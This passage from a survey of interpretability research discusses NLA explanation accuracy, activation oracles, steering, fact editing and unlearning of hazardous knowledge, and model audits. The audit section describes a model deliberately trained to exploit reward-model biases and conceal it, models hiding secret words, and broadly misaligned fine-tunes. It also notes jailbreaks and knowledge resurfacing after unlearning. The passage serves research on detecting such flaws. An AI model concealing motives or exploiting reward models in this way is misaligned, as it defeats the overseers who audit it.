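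The public NLAs for open models do worse. Lek and colleagues had a judge split explanations from the four NLAs that Anthropic released into separate claims and check each claim against the text the model had read. The text contradicted or did not support 76% of the claims for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, 83% for Gemma-3-12B and 93% for Qwen2.5-7B. In one text, Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The Qwen explanation correctly identified the topic as somebody's real name, but gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

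These figures overstate how often the explanations are wrong about the model, because a correct statement about what the model predicts will come next, or about an inference it has made, counts as unsupported if the text doesn't contain it. Despite their errors, the explanations are informative enough that a judge who saw only an explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

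Studies differ on whether further training makes explanations less accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while FVE rose, although they might have expected it to fall, since true claims help reconstruction more. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and found that explanations became less accurate as they became more informative. An index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects correlated with FVE at 0.78 to 0.96. The two studies used different models and judges, so both results may be right, but neither suggests that longer training will reduce false claims.

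Lek and colleagues tried changing the reward instead. In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and learns to remove the noise. In the example with four directions, a noisy activation might lie halfway between right and up. The true explanation "horizontal" rules out up, so it now earns a reward. Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported claims from 78% to 61% on Gemma-3-12B, and from just over 80% to about 72% on the other two models. The explanations remained about as informative. Most of their claims were still unsupported, and Lek and colleagues caution that the new reward doesn't require claims to be true either.

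### Training an NLA on false statements

In the summer of 2026, researchers retrained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B after altering the summaries that Claude writes for the warm start. First they added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to the end of every summary. The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence, but reinforcement learning removed it in fewer than 100 of 780 rounds. Next they asked Claude to express a love of Carthage throughout its summaries, for example by praising Carthaginian merchants in a remark about trade journalism. After 200 rounds, only 0.6% of explanations mentioned Carthage.

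A sentence that appears in every explanation doesn't help the reconstructor distinguish one activation from another. It also takes up space, since explanations were limited to 150 tokens, so training favours replacing it with something informative. Training should therefore reduce any bias from the warm start that adds the same sentence to every explanation, but this reasoning doesn't apply to a false statement that varies with the text.

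To test that case, the researchers told Claude to write statements that were related to the text but entirely false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers trained one NLA on such statements and another on ordinary summaries, then had a judge score how plausible each claim was as a statement about the text.

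| | Ordinary summaries | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| FVE when rebuilding from Claude's text, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false statements almost caught up with the ordinary NLA on reconstruction, even though more than 99% of its claims remained implausible. The ordinary NLA's claims became less plausible as its reconstructions improved, which is consistent with what Lek and colleagues saw.

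The researchers offer two explanations, which could both be true. The first is that a few true fragments account for most of the reconstruction. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word strongly affects the activation at that point. An NLA that they trained on only the final paragraph of each ordinary summary, which describes that word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The second explanation is that the false claims varied with the text in a regular way, so the reconstructor could learn what each kind of falsehood stood for. Claude was told to write nonsense related to the real features of the text, which would give the reconstructor a pattern to learn.

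In an informal follow-up, a third NLA began with attempts to quote the last 64 tokens of the text. It reached an FVE of 0.67 with invented passages. These often had the right subject or tone, and they ended on the right word in the examples the researchers gave. So at least three quite different styles of text, mostly wrong in their details, reconstruct activations about equally well.

The experiment used a small and fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's recipe. It also compared an NLA that is almost always wrong with one that is usually wrong, so it doesn't show that a mostly truthful NLA would have a false counterpart that reconstructs activations equally well. The Opus 4.6 NLA is much more accurate than either, although its FVE was only 0.61. A better model may therefore write truer explanations for reasons that FVE doesn't capture.

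### Reading the model or reading the prompt

A true explanation can be of little use if it only repeats what is in the prompt. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) use "privileged" for information available from a model's internal state but not from its inputs and outputs. They tested earlier readers, including LatentQA's, on questions such as which currency a country uses. On Llama-3.1-8B, the reader answered 64% correctly on average, as did an ordinary copy of the model that received the text but no activations. On Ministral-8B, the copy without activations scored 68% and the reader 61%. Benchmarks like this can't show that a reader has learned anything about the model.

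Li and colleagues trained the target model, but not the LatentQA reader, on biographies of invented people. When a person's details fitted the stereotypes that go with their name, the reader gave the right country 72% of the time. This fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the details among the people, and to zero when the names and details were completely made up. They then trained the reader, but not the target model, on the invented facts. A faithful reader should have been unable to answer, but this one gave the invented answers to between 12% and 45% of the questions, depending on the topic. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, because each topic had at most ten possible answers.

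The failures have a second possible cause. In a related test, a linear probe did no better overall than the reader at finding the invented facts, so those activations may not have contained them in a readable form. That would explain why the reader missed the facts, but not why it answered anyway from its own knowledge.

Li and colleagues did not test NLAs, and there is some evidence that NLAs can do better. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. When the NLA described the difference between such a model's activations and the original model's, it named the word for most of the models. A reader that only restated the prompt could not have named it. Further training on activation differences improved the NLA's results on models it had not been trained on.

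Activation oracles, which answer a researcher's questions, have had more trouble. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reports tests of public oracles for Qwen3 on three tasks where nearby text could not supply the answer:

- predicting the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it;
- recognising reasoning that the model had bent to suit the user's preference without mentioning the user;
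- identifying what information was missing from a logic puzzle.

The oracles were at or near chance on all three. For arithmetic, they gave the same few numbers whatever the problem. They did better at explaining why a model had backtracked in its reasoning, but a follow-up experiment suggested they were mostly repeating keywords from the surrounding text. They also had some ability to detect steering before it affected the output.

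*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) changed the training data and fed the oracle activations from more layers. This made the oracles noticeably easier to use but improved their abilities only marginally. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways to measure how far to trust each answer, using models with hidden words. The best measure for free-text answers was how often twenty sampled answers agreed. But agreement, like repetition across tokens in an NLA, can't reveal a guess that the oracle makes every time.

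### Why a linear feature has less room to invent

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also learn by rebuilding activations, so the same argument applies to them, but their labels play no part in the reconstruction. An SAE's reconstruction score would be the same if its features had no meaning anyone could put into words. If someone labels a feature "coffee" when it detects the letters "coff", they can correct the label without changing the SAE. In an NLA, the reconstructor receives the text itself, so correcting a false claim may make the reconstruction worse.

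A feature's score comes from a weighted sum, which doesn't contain facts about kings or currencies that could produce a plausible but false detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore presume that SAEs and probes have less capacity to hallucinate than NLAs do.

This simplicity also limits what a feature can detect. In the example with four directions, no single feature separates the horizontal activations from the vertical ones, because any threshold that both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) pass also lets through at least one of (0, 1) and (0, −1). An SAE would need two features, and a reader of the labels would have to notice that they belong together. A verbalizer can write "horizontal", although the usual NLA reward would not have encouraged it to.

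Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, try to combine free-text answers with features that people can inspect. Their system has an encoder much like an SAE's and a decoder that is a copy of the model under study with small trained additions. For each activation a, the encoder computes

a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b_enc),

where the rows of W_enc are 32,768 concept directions, b_enc is an offset, TopK keeps the 16 largest scores and sets the others to zero, and W_emb turns those scores into a vector that the decoder can read. The decoder receives a′ and a question. It never receives a, and the encoder never receives the question, so the 16 concepts can't be a selection made to suit a particular answer.

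Huang and colleagues give the encoder activations from 16 tokens of a web text, and the decoder has to predict the next 16 tokens rather than rebuild the activations. They then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the model has assumed about a user, such as their job. On gender and age, two traits left out of this training, the system came to match a LatentQA reader that had access to the full activations.

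On harder tasks, restricting the decoder to 16 concepts sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. When a jailbreak disguised a harmful request as part of a dream, the restricted decoder recognised the danger 50% of the time, while the other methods stayed below 30%. On another jailbreak, removing the restriction more than tripled the decoder's success rate. The unrestricted decoder was also best at detecting that a model had copied an answer from a secret hint.

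The main benefit is that a surprising answer can be checked against the concepts that were active. Researchers asked the decoder whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was more concerned about the user or itself when it refused harmful requests. The decoder's answers mentioned legal liability about half the time, though the model's own answers usually cited user safety. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal contexts. That description also included full stops and future events, so the concept may have been active because of those instead. The evidence was better in another case, where the model wrongly answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder sometimes mentioned dates, and concepts related to dates were active over 90% of the time. Earlier research had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected this error.

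Passing answers through concepts limits the information the decoder has, but the decoder is a language model, so it can still write guesses. As with an activation oracle, a researcher can't edit the answer and turn it back into an activation.

### Steering with a false explanation

A text edit can help control a model even if neither the original explanation nor the edited one is true, because the edit uses only the difference between their reconstructions. Suppose the reconstructor treats the name of any Korean king as a sign of Korean history. If the explanation names a Korean king that the prompt never mentioned, replacing him with a French king could still move the model from Korean history towards French history. The rabbit edit is an example, since it started from a partly false explanation.

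A successful edit shows that the direction between two texts affects the model's behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the original text was true. The edit from "rewarded" to "penalized", for example, doesn't establish whether the model held a belief about rewards.

An edit can also fail because of the reconstructor rather than the model. If the edit changes a claim that has little effect on the reconstruction, as seems true of most specific claims in Dingeto's test, the difference between the two reconstructions may be mostly noise. Rescaling turns that noise into a strong push in a more or less arbitrary direction, and the experimenter may conclude that the explanation was false. Checking the length of the difference before rescaling it would help catch this.

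Nobody appears to have tested whether true explanations make better steering vectors than false ones. The Qwen2.5-7B experiment produced two NLAs that are almost ideal for this test, because they have nearly equal FVE but very different accuracy. The researchers compared only their reconstructions and the plausibility of their text. If the same edits steered equally well with both NLAs, accuracy would matter little for steering.

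*VERS* (2026) finds points where a model solving a mathematical problem is about to check its work, and edits the NLA's explanation so that it predicts a continuation of the solution instead. The resulting direction changes how the model reasons. However, the experiments did not test generic text written by hand in place of the NLA's explanation, so they don't show that the explanation contributed anything. The reconstructor might produce an equally good vector from two made-up sentences.

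Šekrst and Geld propose a check for individual claims about what a state does. A researcher would edit the claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction stays the same, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim, and the researcher should mark it as unverified. If the reconstruction changes, the researcher would steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts. They have not run this check, and even if the model behaved as predicted, the vector might have supplied the idea instead of revealing it.

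Another approach is to judge explanations by their predictions instead of by reconstruction. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) builds a test from claims that a particular prompt edit will change how often a model does something. One claim is that renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" affects whether the model misstates the function's range. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed it by at most 15. The answers come from running the model, so a code shared only by the verbalizer and reconstructor can't affect them. The same design could test claims about activations by intervening on the activations instead of editing the prompt.

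## Correcting answers, editing facts and removing knowledge

Editing a model is harder than steering it, because the change has to be narrow and usually has to last. Steering can count as successful when the model mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer. But an edit that makes a model place one Spanish university in Sweden should work however the question is worded, and should not change where the model places any other university.

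### Measuring an edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, turn the customary checks on reliability, generality and locality into scores between 0 and 1. Let p be the probability that the model gives the new answer before the edit, and p′ the probability afterwards. The rewrite score is

(p′ − p) / (1 − p),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved. If the edit raises the probability of "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.80, the score is 0.78/0.98, or about 0.8. The paraphrase score applies the same formula to rewordings of the prompt. The neighbourhood score uses prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should stay the same:

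1 − |p′ − p| / (0.5 + |p − 0.5|).

The denominator is the largest change possible in either direction. If the edit also raises the probability of "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.51 for a different Spanish university, the neighbourhood score is 1 − 0.49/0.98 = 0.5.

Removing knowledge has to be tested differently, because there is no new answer to look for. Researchers check that accuracy on the unwanted questions falls to chance, which is 25% with four options, and that accuracy on other questions does not drop. A score far below chance would indicate that the model still has some information about the right answer, because it could not consistently avoid that answer otherwise. Even a model that scores at chance may only have stopped expressing what it knows. As Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) note in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, the knowledge can then resurface under indirect prompts, jailbreaks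 or a little retraining.

### Turning a direction into a weight change

Removing a feature direction from a layer's output is equivalent to a small change in that layer's weights. Suppose the layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W and adds the result to the residual stream. Let d be a direction of length 1, dᵀ the same vector written as a row, and I the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. Subtracting the part of Wx that lies along d gives

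Wx − d(dᵀWx) = (I − ddᵀ)Wx,

so the same result comes from replacing W with

W′ = (I − ddᵀ)W = W − d(dᵀW).

The subtracted matrix is a column multiplied by a row, so this is a rank-one change. If the layer used to output (4, 3) and d is (0.6, 0.8), the new weights output (1.12, −0.84), which is at right angles to d. The change requires no intervention while the model runs, and it stays in any copy of the new weights.

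Other layers can still write along direction d, so removing it from the whole residual stream requires editing every matrix that writes there. The edit also differs from setting an SAE feature to zero, which changes only the tokens where the feature is active. No fixed matrix can reproduce that condition exactly. A constant steering vector is easier to make permanent because it can be added to a layer's bias.

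ROME, the weight-editing method from 2022, also makes a rank-one change, but a more selective one. It adds a matrix ukᵀ, which changes the layer's output by (k · x)u for an input x. If k matches the inputs that one subject produces and few others, the edit mostly affects that subject, whereas projecting out d affects every input. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to make removal more precise by splitting each neuron's output vector into features and removing only the directions that belong to the unwanted concept.

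### Swapping one name for another

In a test where researchers know exactly what should change, SAE features have edited almost as well as directions built from labelled data. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", GPT-2 Small continues with "Mary". Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a supervised direction for each name by subtracting the overall average activation from the average over sentences with that name as the recipient. To replace Mary with Mike, they compute

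a′ = a − u_Mary + u_Mike.

An SAE has no feature guaranteed to mean "the recipient is Mary", so the researchers search for suitable ones. They run the model on the original sentence and on the same sentence with Mike in it, which gives activations a and a*. From the features active in each, they choose a set R to remove and a set A to add so as to minimise

‖a − Σ_R z_f d_f + Σ_A z*_f d_f − a*‖².

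In the main comparison, the researchers remove one feature and add one, to match the supervised edit. An edit counts as accurate if the model then predicts the same next word as when they insert a* itself. They also measure how much of the activation the edit removes, because an SAE with one feature for each whole sentence could pass the accuracy test without separating the names from anything else.

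*Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (Makelov, 2024) reports that the best type of SAE, which keeps a fixed number of features active, almost matched the supervised directions, but under favourable conditions. The successful SAEs had trained on this kind of sentence, and those trained on general web text did worse. Makelov also allowed three active features per activation because three attributes were already known to matter. The search also used a*, whereas someone correcting a real error may have no example of the right internal state. Like the swap from Texas to California, these edits last only as long as the intervention.

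### Removing dangerous knowledge

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, used features to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from two small Gemma models. They tested this on the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. One model answered 560 of the 1,273 questions correctly, but only 172 correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. They kept only those 172, to exclude questions the model had answered correctly by guessing.

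One feature responds to text about natural selection and adaptation. When it was set to zero on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, the model still chose the right answer, A, with a probability above 99%. At about −20, the model chose C with the same confidence. This looks more like swapping one answer for another than forgetting, although a model that had lost the fact and was guessing would also be wrong in about 18 of the 24 orders of the answer choices, and this one was wrong in 19. The lack of effect at zero also suggests that projecting out a single feature's direction may achieve little, even though it is mathematically easy.

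Clamping several features to negative values made the model forget about as much as RMU, a fine-tuning method that pushes activations on the unwanted texts towards a random direction. Clamping harmed answers to unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did, but harmed the prediction of ordinary web text less. Farrell and colleagues then still used each feature to decide when to intervene, but pushed activations along a random feature's direction instead of its own. This made forgetting much weaker in Gemma-2-2B but worked just as well in the older Gemma-2B, so in that model the method may only have been detecting biology questions and disrupting the model when they appeared.

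*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) identifies one likely reason for the side effects, which is that the clamp acts at any token where a feature is active, whatever the rest of the text is about. The clamp also leaves the knowledge in the weights, so anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the clamp.

In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) address both problems by using features to guide fine-tuning. They find features that are active more often and more strongly on hazardous texts than on harmless texts from the same field. They then train small LoRA additions to suppress those features on the hazardous texts while keeping the model's activations on the harmless texts close to their original values. The table compares their results for biology with those of RMU and ELM, another weight-based method. Fluency runs from 0 to 2, and the other columns are percentages of correct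 answers.

| Model and method | Hazardous questions (lower is better) | Harmless biology | General knowledge | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 1.24 |
| ELM | 41.4 | 62.2 | 55.3 | 0.25 |
| RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B, original | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.3 | 1.07 |
| ELM | 27.8 | 40.5 | 35.8 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 27.8 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 0.76 |
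| CRISP | 29.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 | 0.92 |

CRISP preserves much more harmless biology knowledge than RMU does, and on Llama it also removes more hazardous knowledge. This is the best evidence that features can improve a lasting edit. Some of CRISP's advantage in fluency may come from training on 20 sentences chosen to preserve coherent writing about the subject, which RMU doesn't do, rather than from its use of features. The results for cybersecurity are weaker. On Gemma, CRISP's combined score for forgetting, retention and fluency was 49.0, higher than the two competing methods but lower than the unmodified model's 52.6.

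### Forgetting one person

Privacy requests cover much narrower knowledge than "hazardous biology", and ordinary SAEs work poorly for them. Zehavi and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training objective. Let E_j be the energy of concept j, the average squared length of its contribution to the activations. If the SAE captures a further share ΔC_j of that energy, the reconstruction error falls by E_jΔC_j. In one layer of a Qwen model, they measured about 329 times as much energy in the main background directions as in the main directions specific to the people to be forgotten. At that ratio, capturing another 1% of the background energy reduces the error about 3.29 times as much as capturing all the energy specific to those people.

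SCALPEL adds a contrastive term to SAE training. It uses rewritten and back-translated texts about each invented author in a test set called TOFU, and trains the SAE to represent texts about the same author similarly to each other and differently from background texts. A feature's selectivity is its average activity on the author's texts divided by its average activity on the background texts. The five most selective features averaged 1.9 for an ordinary SAE and 24.5 for SCALPEL. In three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, subtracting SCALPEL's selected features balanced forgetting and general ability much better than subtracting an ordinary SAE's features, and was competitive with RMU and another fine-tuning method.

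Selectivity was an imperfect guide to individual features because it measures when a feature is active, not what its direction does. SCALPEL is also a filter that has to keep running, because the weights still contain the information. It might be enough for a company that controls access to its model, but it would not protect anyone once the weights were public.

### Reading an error without correcting it

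Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that researchers should judge interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible. By that standard, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report discouraging results in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave models 400 patient cases, 144 of which physicians had judged hazardous, and searched each answer for words that recommended urgent action. Qwen2.5-7B flagged only 65 of the 144 hazardous cases. But a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982, so the activations seemed to contain information that the model's answers did not reflect.

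They tried to correct the missed cases with SAE features, activation patching and a steering vector. They also tested Steerling-8B, a model built to pass its computation through 33,732 labelled medical concepts that a user can adjust. The Steerling counts cover only the cases written by a physician.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
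| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, 20 SAE features clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Adjusting Steerling's hazard concepts did no better than adjusting random ones. Nearly all its concept activations are close to zero, so the model probably does most of its computation without using the concepts. Labelled concepts are of little use for controlling a model if its computation mostly bypasses them.

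For Qwen, activation patching and the steering vector are nearly the same method. Both use the average activation on detected hazards minus the average on missed ones, taken from neighbouring layers. The vector helps at high strength, but Basu and colleagues built it from the same cases they tested it on. The comparison also leaves out the 256 benign cases, so the gain of 15 detections may have come with many new false alarms.

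The SAE result is weak evidence about SAEs in general. Basu and colleagues trained their own SAE on only 62,662 activations, and about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at a typical token, which is far from sparse. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But clamping random features also had no effect at all, even though random directions changed several answers elsewhere in the study. The clamp may therefore have been too weak, or may not have been applied to the model.

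The gap between what the model represents and what it does is also smaller than the 53 percentage points Basu and colleagues report. They subtract the detection rate of 45% from the AUROC of 98%, but these are different quantities. A better search for urgent advice raises the detection rate to 73%. The probe may also have learned to recognise where a case came from. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases but only 68 of the 256 benign ones, and the rest are real patient messages. A probe that could only tell the two sources apart would reach an AUROC of about 83%. Some gap probably remains, and Basu and colleagues sensibly propose using the probe to flag cases for human review instead of trying to make the model correct itself.

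Correcting one visible mistake is much easier. In *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026), eight machine-learning practitioners were asked to debug CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by turning SAE components up or down. All eight corrected both kinds of error, sometimes without identifying the cause. But they could see the right label and keep adjusting until the model gave it, and they warned that such corrections might have side effects or fail on other images.

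### Weight edits guided by text

Evidence on using text explanations for lasting edits is limited. The most direct example, *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024), predates NLAs. It inserts an activation from LLaMA-2-70B-Chat into a prompt that asks the same model to summarise a message, and treats the summary as a description of the activation. This method needs no trained verbalizer.

To change a fact, they look for the earliest layers where the activation reads as the old answer. They then run the model on a prompt that asserts the new answer, and pick an activation v that reads as that answer. Finally they adjust the chosen layer f to reduce

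‖v − f(h)‖²,

where h is the layer's input, with a second term that keeps its output on Wikipedia text close to the original. The descriptions are used only to choose the layer and the target. No reconstructor turns text into a vector, so v is always an activation that the model really produced.

They tested the method on 844 facts. In the table, fine-tuning changes only the last layer, and the final column is the harmonic mean of the others.

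| Method | New answer given | Also on a paraphrase | Unrelated fact kept | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 82.1% | 12.4% | 54.4% | 27.0% |
| RepE | 10.1% | 3.0% | 98.0% | 6.8% |
| ROME | 51.0% | 33.3% | 94.9% | 49.8% |
| SelfIE | 58.4% | 36.1% | 90.4% | 53.7% |

Chen and colleagues report harmonic means of 56.9% for ROME and 59.8% for SelfIE. These figures don't follow from their own columns, but SelfIE leads either way. A more serious problem is that they had only enough computing power to run ROME on the last five layers. ROME normally edits early or middle layers, where it achieves an average rewrite score of 99% on the smaller GPT-J. SelfIE's small lead is therefore over a version of ROME that was at a disadvantage.

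Another experiment gives better evidence that the descriptions help. Chen and colleagues told the model to value humans above aliens, then edited one layer so that the layer's output would read as a statement about equality. On 100 new scenarios, the edited model favoured equal treatment 96 times. It did so once when they chose the activations at random instead of by their descriptions. This shows that the choice of activations matters, but a researcher might have chosen equally well from the prompts alone.

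Researchers also trained a layer to stop producing activations whose descriptions mentioned harmful objects, using a single question about petrol bombs. A jailbreak obtained harmful answers to 89% of requests on other subjects before this training and 4% afterwards, while the model kept 96% of the facts in a separate test. The researchers describe this as erasing harmful knowledge, but resistance to one jailbreak doesn't establish that the knowledge is gone.

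An NLA could in principle supply the target for such an edit. Adding the vector from a rewritten explanation to a layer's offset would make the change permanent, but the change would then affect every token of every text, not just the token the explanation describes.

### Why finding a fact doesn't show where to edit it

SelfIE finds the layer that stores a fact and edits the fact there, which seems a natural approach. Hase and colleagues tested the assumption behind it with causal tracing. They add noise to the subject of a prompt so that the model no longer produces the answer, then restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the answer's probability returns. For a prompt about the Space Needle, noise reduces the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some layers raises the probability again, those layers carry the fact.

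Hase et al. (2023) applied causal tracing to 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one with ROME at several layers. At the layer ROME normally uses, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

Tracing may have explained little partly because there was little variation left to explain. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the layer's apparent importance may come largely from the failure at the last layer. But the result also held for paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, for other editing methods and for a second model. Tracing also didn't help much when the aim was to erase or strengthen a fact, where knowing its location ought to be most useful. Across all the variants, tracing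 explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that editing one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing shows where information is carried during a normal run, but an editor needs to know where a change will alter the answer without altering much else. Tracing was still useful for choosing which token to edit at, since ROME works best at the last token of the subject.

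The same distinction applies to features and text explanations. An NLA could correctly report that an activation at layer 18 of GPT-J contains "Seattle", but the best place to change the answer might still be layer 6. We could not learn this from a more accurate explanation of layer 18. Even if an edit at layer 6 succeeded, the fact might still not have been stored there.

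## What audits of models show about using the methods together

Knowing what an activation represents can help explain why a model behaves as it does, even though it may not show where to edit the model. This is useful in an audit, where investigators look for unwanted behaviour and try to find its cause. Researchers combine these methods most often in audits, reading a transcript with one tool and intervening with another.

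### A model with a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had deliberately given flaws. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores answers in place of a human judge. The flawed model was first trained on invented documents about a paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 biases common to all reward models. These included a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

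In the auditing game, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questions this model, examines it with whatever tools the researchers allow, and writes a report. To win, the agent must go beyond noticing the chocolate and establish in its report that the model knows about these biases as a documented flaw in reward models.

According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA and no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA across the answer, and found explanations that mentioned known reward-model biases. These explanations appeared most often at the token that marks the start of the model's turn.

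An SAE trained on the same kind of generic data, at the same layer, did not reliably help. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea connecting them. An earlier auditing agent had succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the documents about the Oxford paper, but failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the successful SAE was mainly a complicated way of searching for incriminating documents. In a real audit, auditors would not know which documents to include in the training data.

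The NLA had an advantage in this comparison, though. Both of its halves started as copies of the flawed model, so they had already learned from the documents, while the SAE had not. The verbalizer sometimes named the Oxford study, but it could have recalled the study from its own training after picking up a vaguer hint in the activation. This weakens the evidence that the activation itself contained the information. It doesn't make the method less useful, because an auditor with access to the model's weights can make the same kind of copy. One check would be to run the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku and see whether it still mentions reward-model biases.

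The choice of layer also depended on earlier work with features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA just before the model's midpoint, where Lindsey and colleagues had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular biases but never the general idea of reward-model bias. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have no such feature to guide them and might well choose the wrong layer.

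NLAs helped agents connect a quirk to its cause, but did not significantly increase the number of quirks they found. They also gave no benefit when agents could search the pretraining data, because a search for "reward model" found the relevant documents almost immediately. Agents with access to all the training data did worse than agents with only the pretraining data, apparently because they expected the problem to come from later training and looked there first. An NLA did raise the win rate for agents with access to all the training data.

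Even with an NLA, at least 85% of the audits without training data failed. If runs were independent, an auditor would need 15 to 19 of them for a 90% chance of at least one correct report, and would still have to recognise it among the others. The researchers had also changed an earlier grading rubric to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. They checked the new rubric against 22 reports they had graded by hand, but the change makes the win rates hard to compare with those of the earlier agent.

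### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original

Activation oracles have done well on other auditing tasks, such as finding a secret word that a model had learned to hint at but never say. In *Activation Oracles*, they matched or beat the best previous method on three of four tasks, even though they had never been trained on activations from the altered models. Anthropic notes that on the fourth task, prompting alone could get the model to reveal its secret.

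Blasi Núñez and colleagues made a rare comparison between text explanations and a method that uses steering. They audited three versions of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned to give harmful advice on one subject and become misaligned more broadly. Each method received the difference between the altered model's activations and the original's. The Activation Difference Lens prompts the model to describe this difference, lists the words the difference promotes, and steers with it to see what the model writes. The table gives average grades, on a scale of 1 to 5, for an agent's account of what had changed.

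| Harmful advice | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Questions to the models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky investments | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medicine | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The NLA did worse partly because its explanations usually opened with a label for the genre and format, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned the subject of the advice only in passing. The agent took these recurring labels to be the main finding. The NLA had also been trained on whole activations, not differences. The study covered only three altered models, with five gradings of each, so the order of the top two methods is uncertain. It also doesn't separate the effect of steering from that of the rest of the lens. Still, it shows that steering can help people read a model as well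 as control it, because exaggerated behaviour is easier to recognise.

### From a strange reply to faulty training data

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA over a transcript with a Russian reply, the explanations mentioned Russian well before the model answered, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In the five transcripts they examined, each with a different language, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and almost never any other foreign language.

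The model's apparent fixation on the user's "real" native language suggested that the cause might be training examples with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. A model trained on these would learn to guess the original language from slight hints in the English. The researchers later found training data like this.

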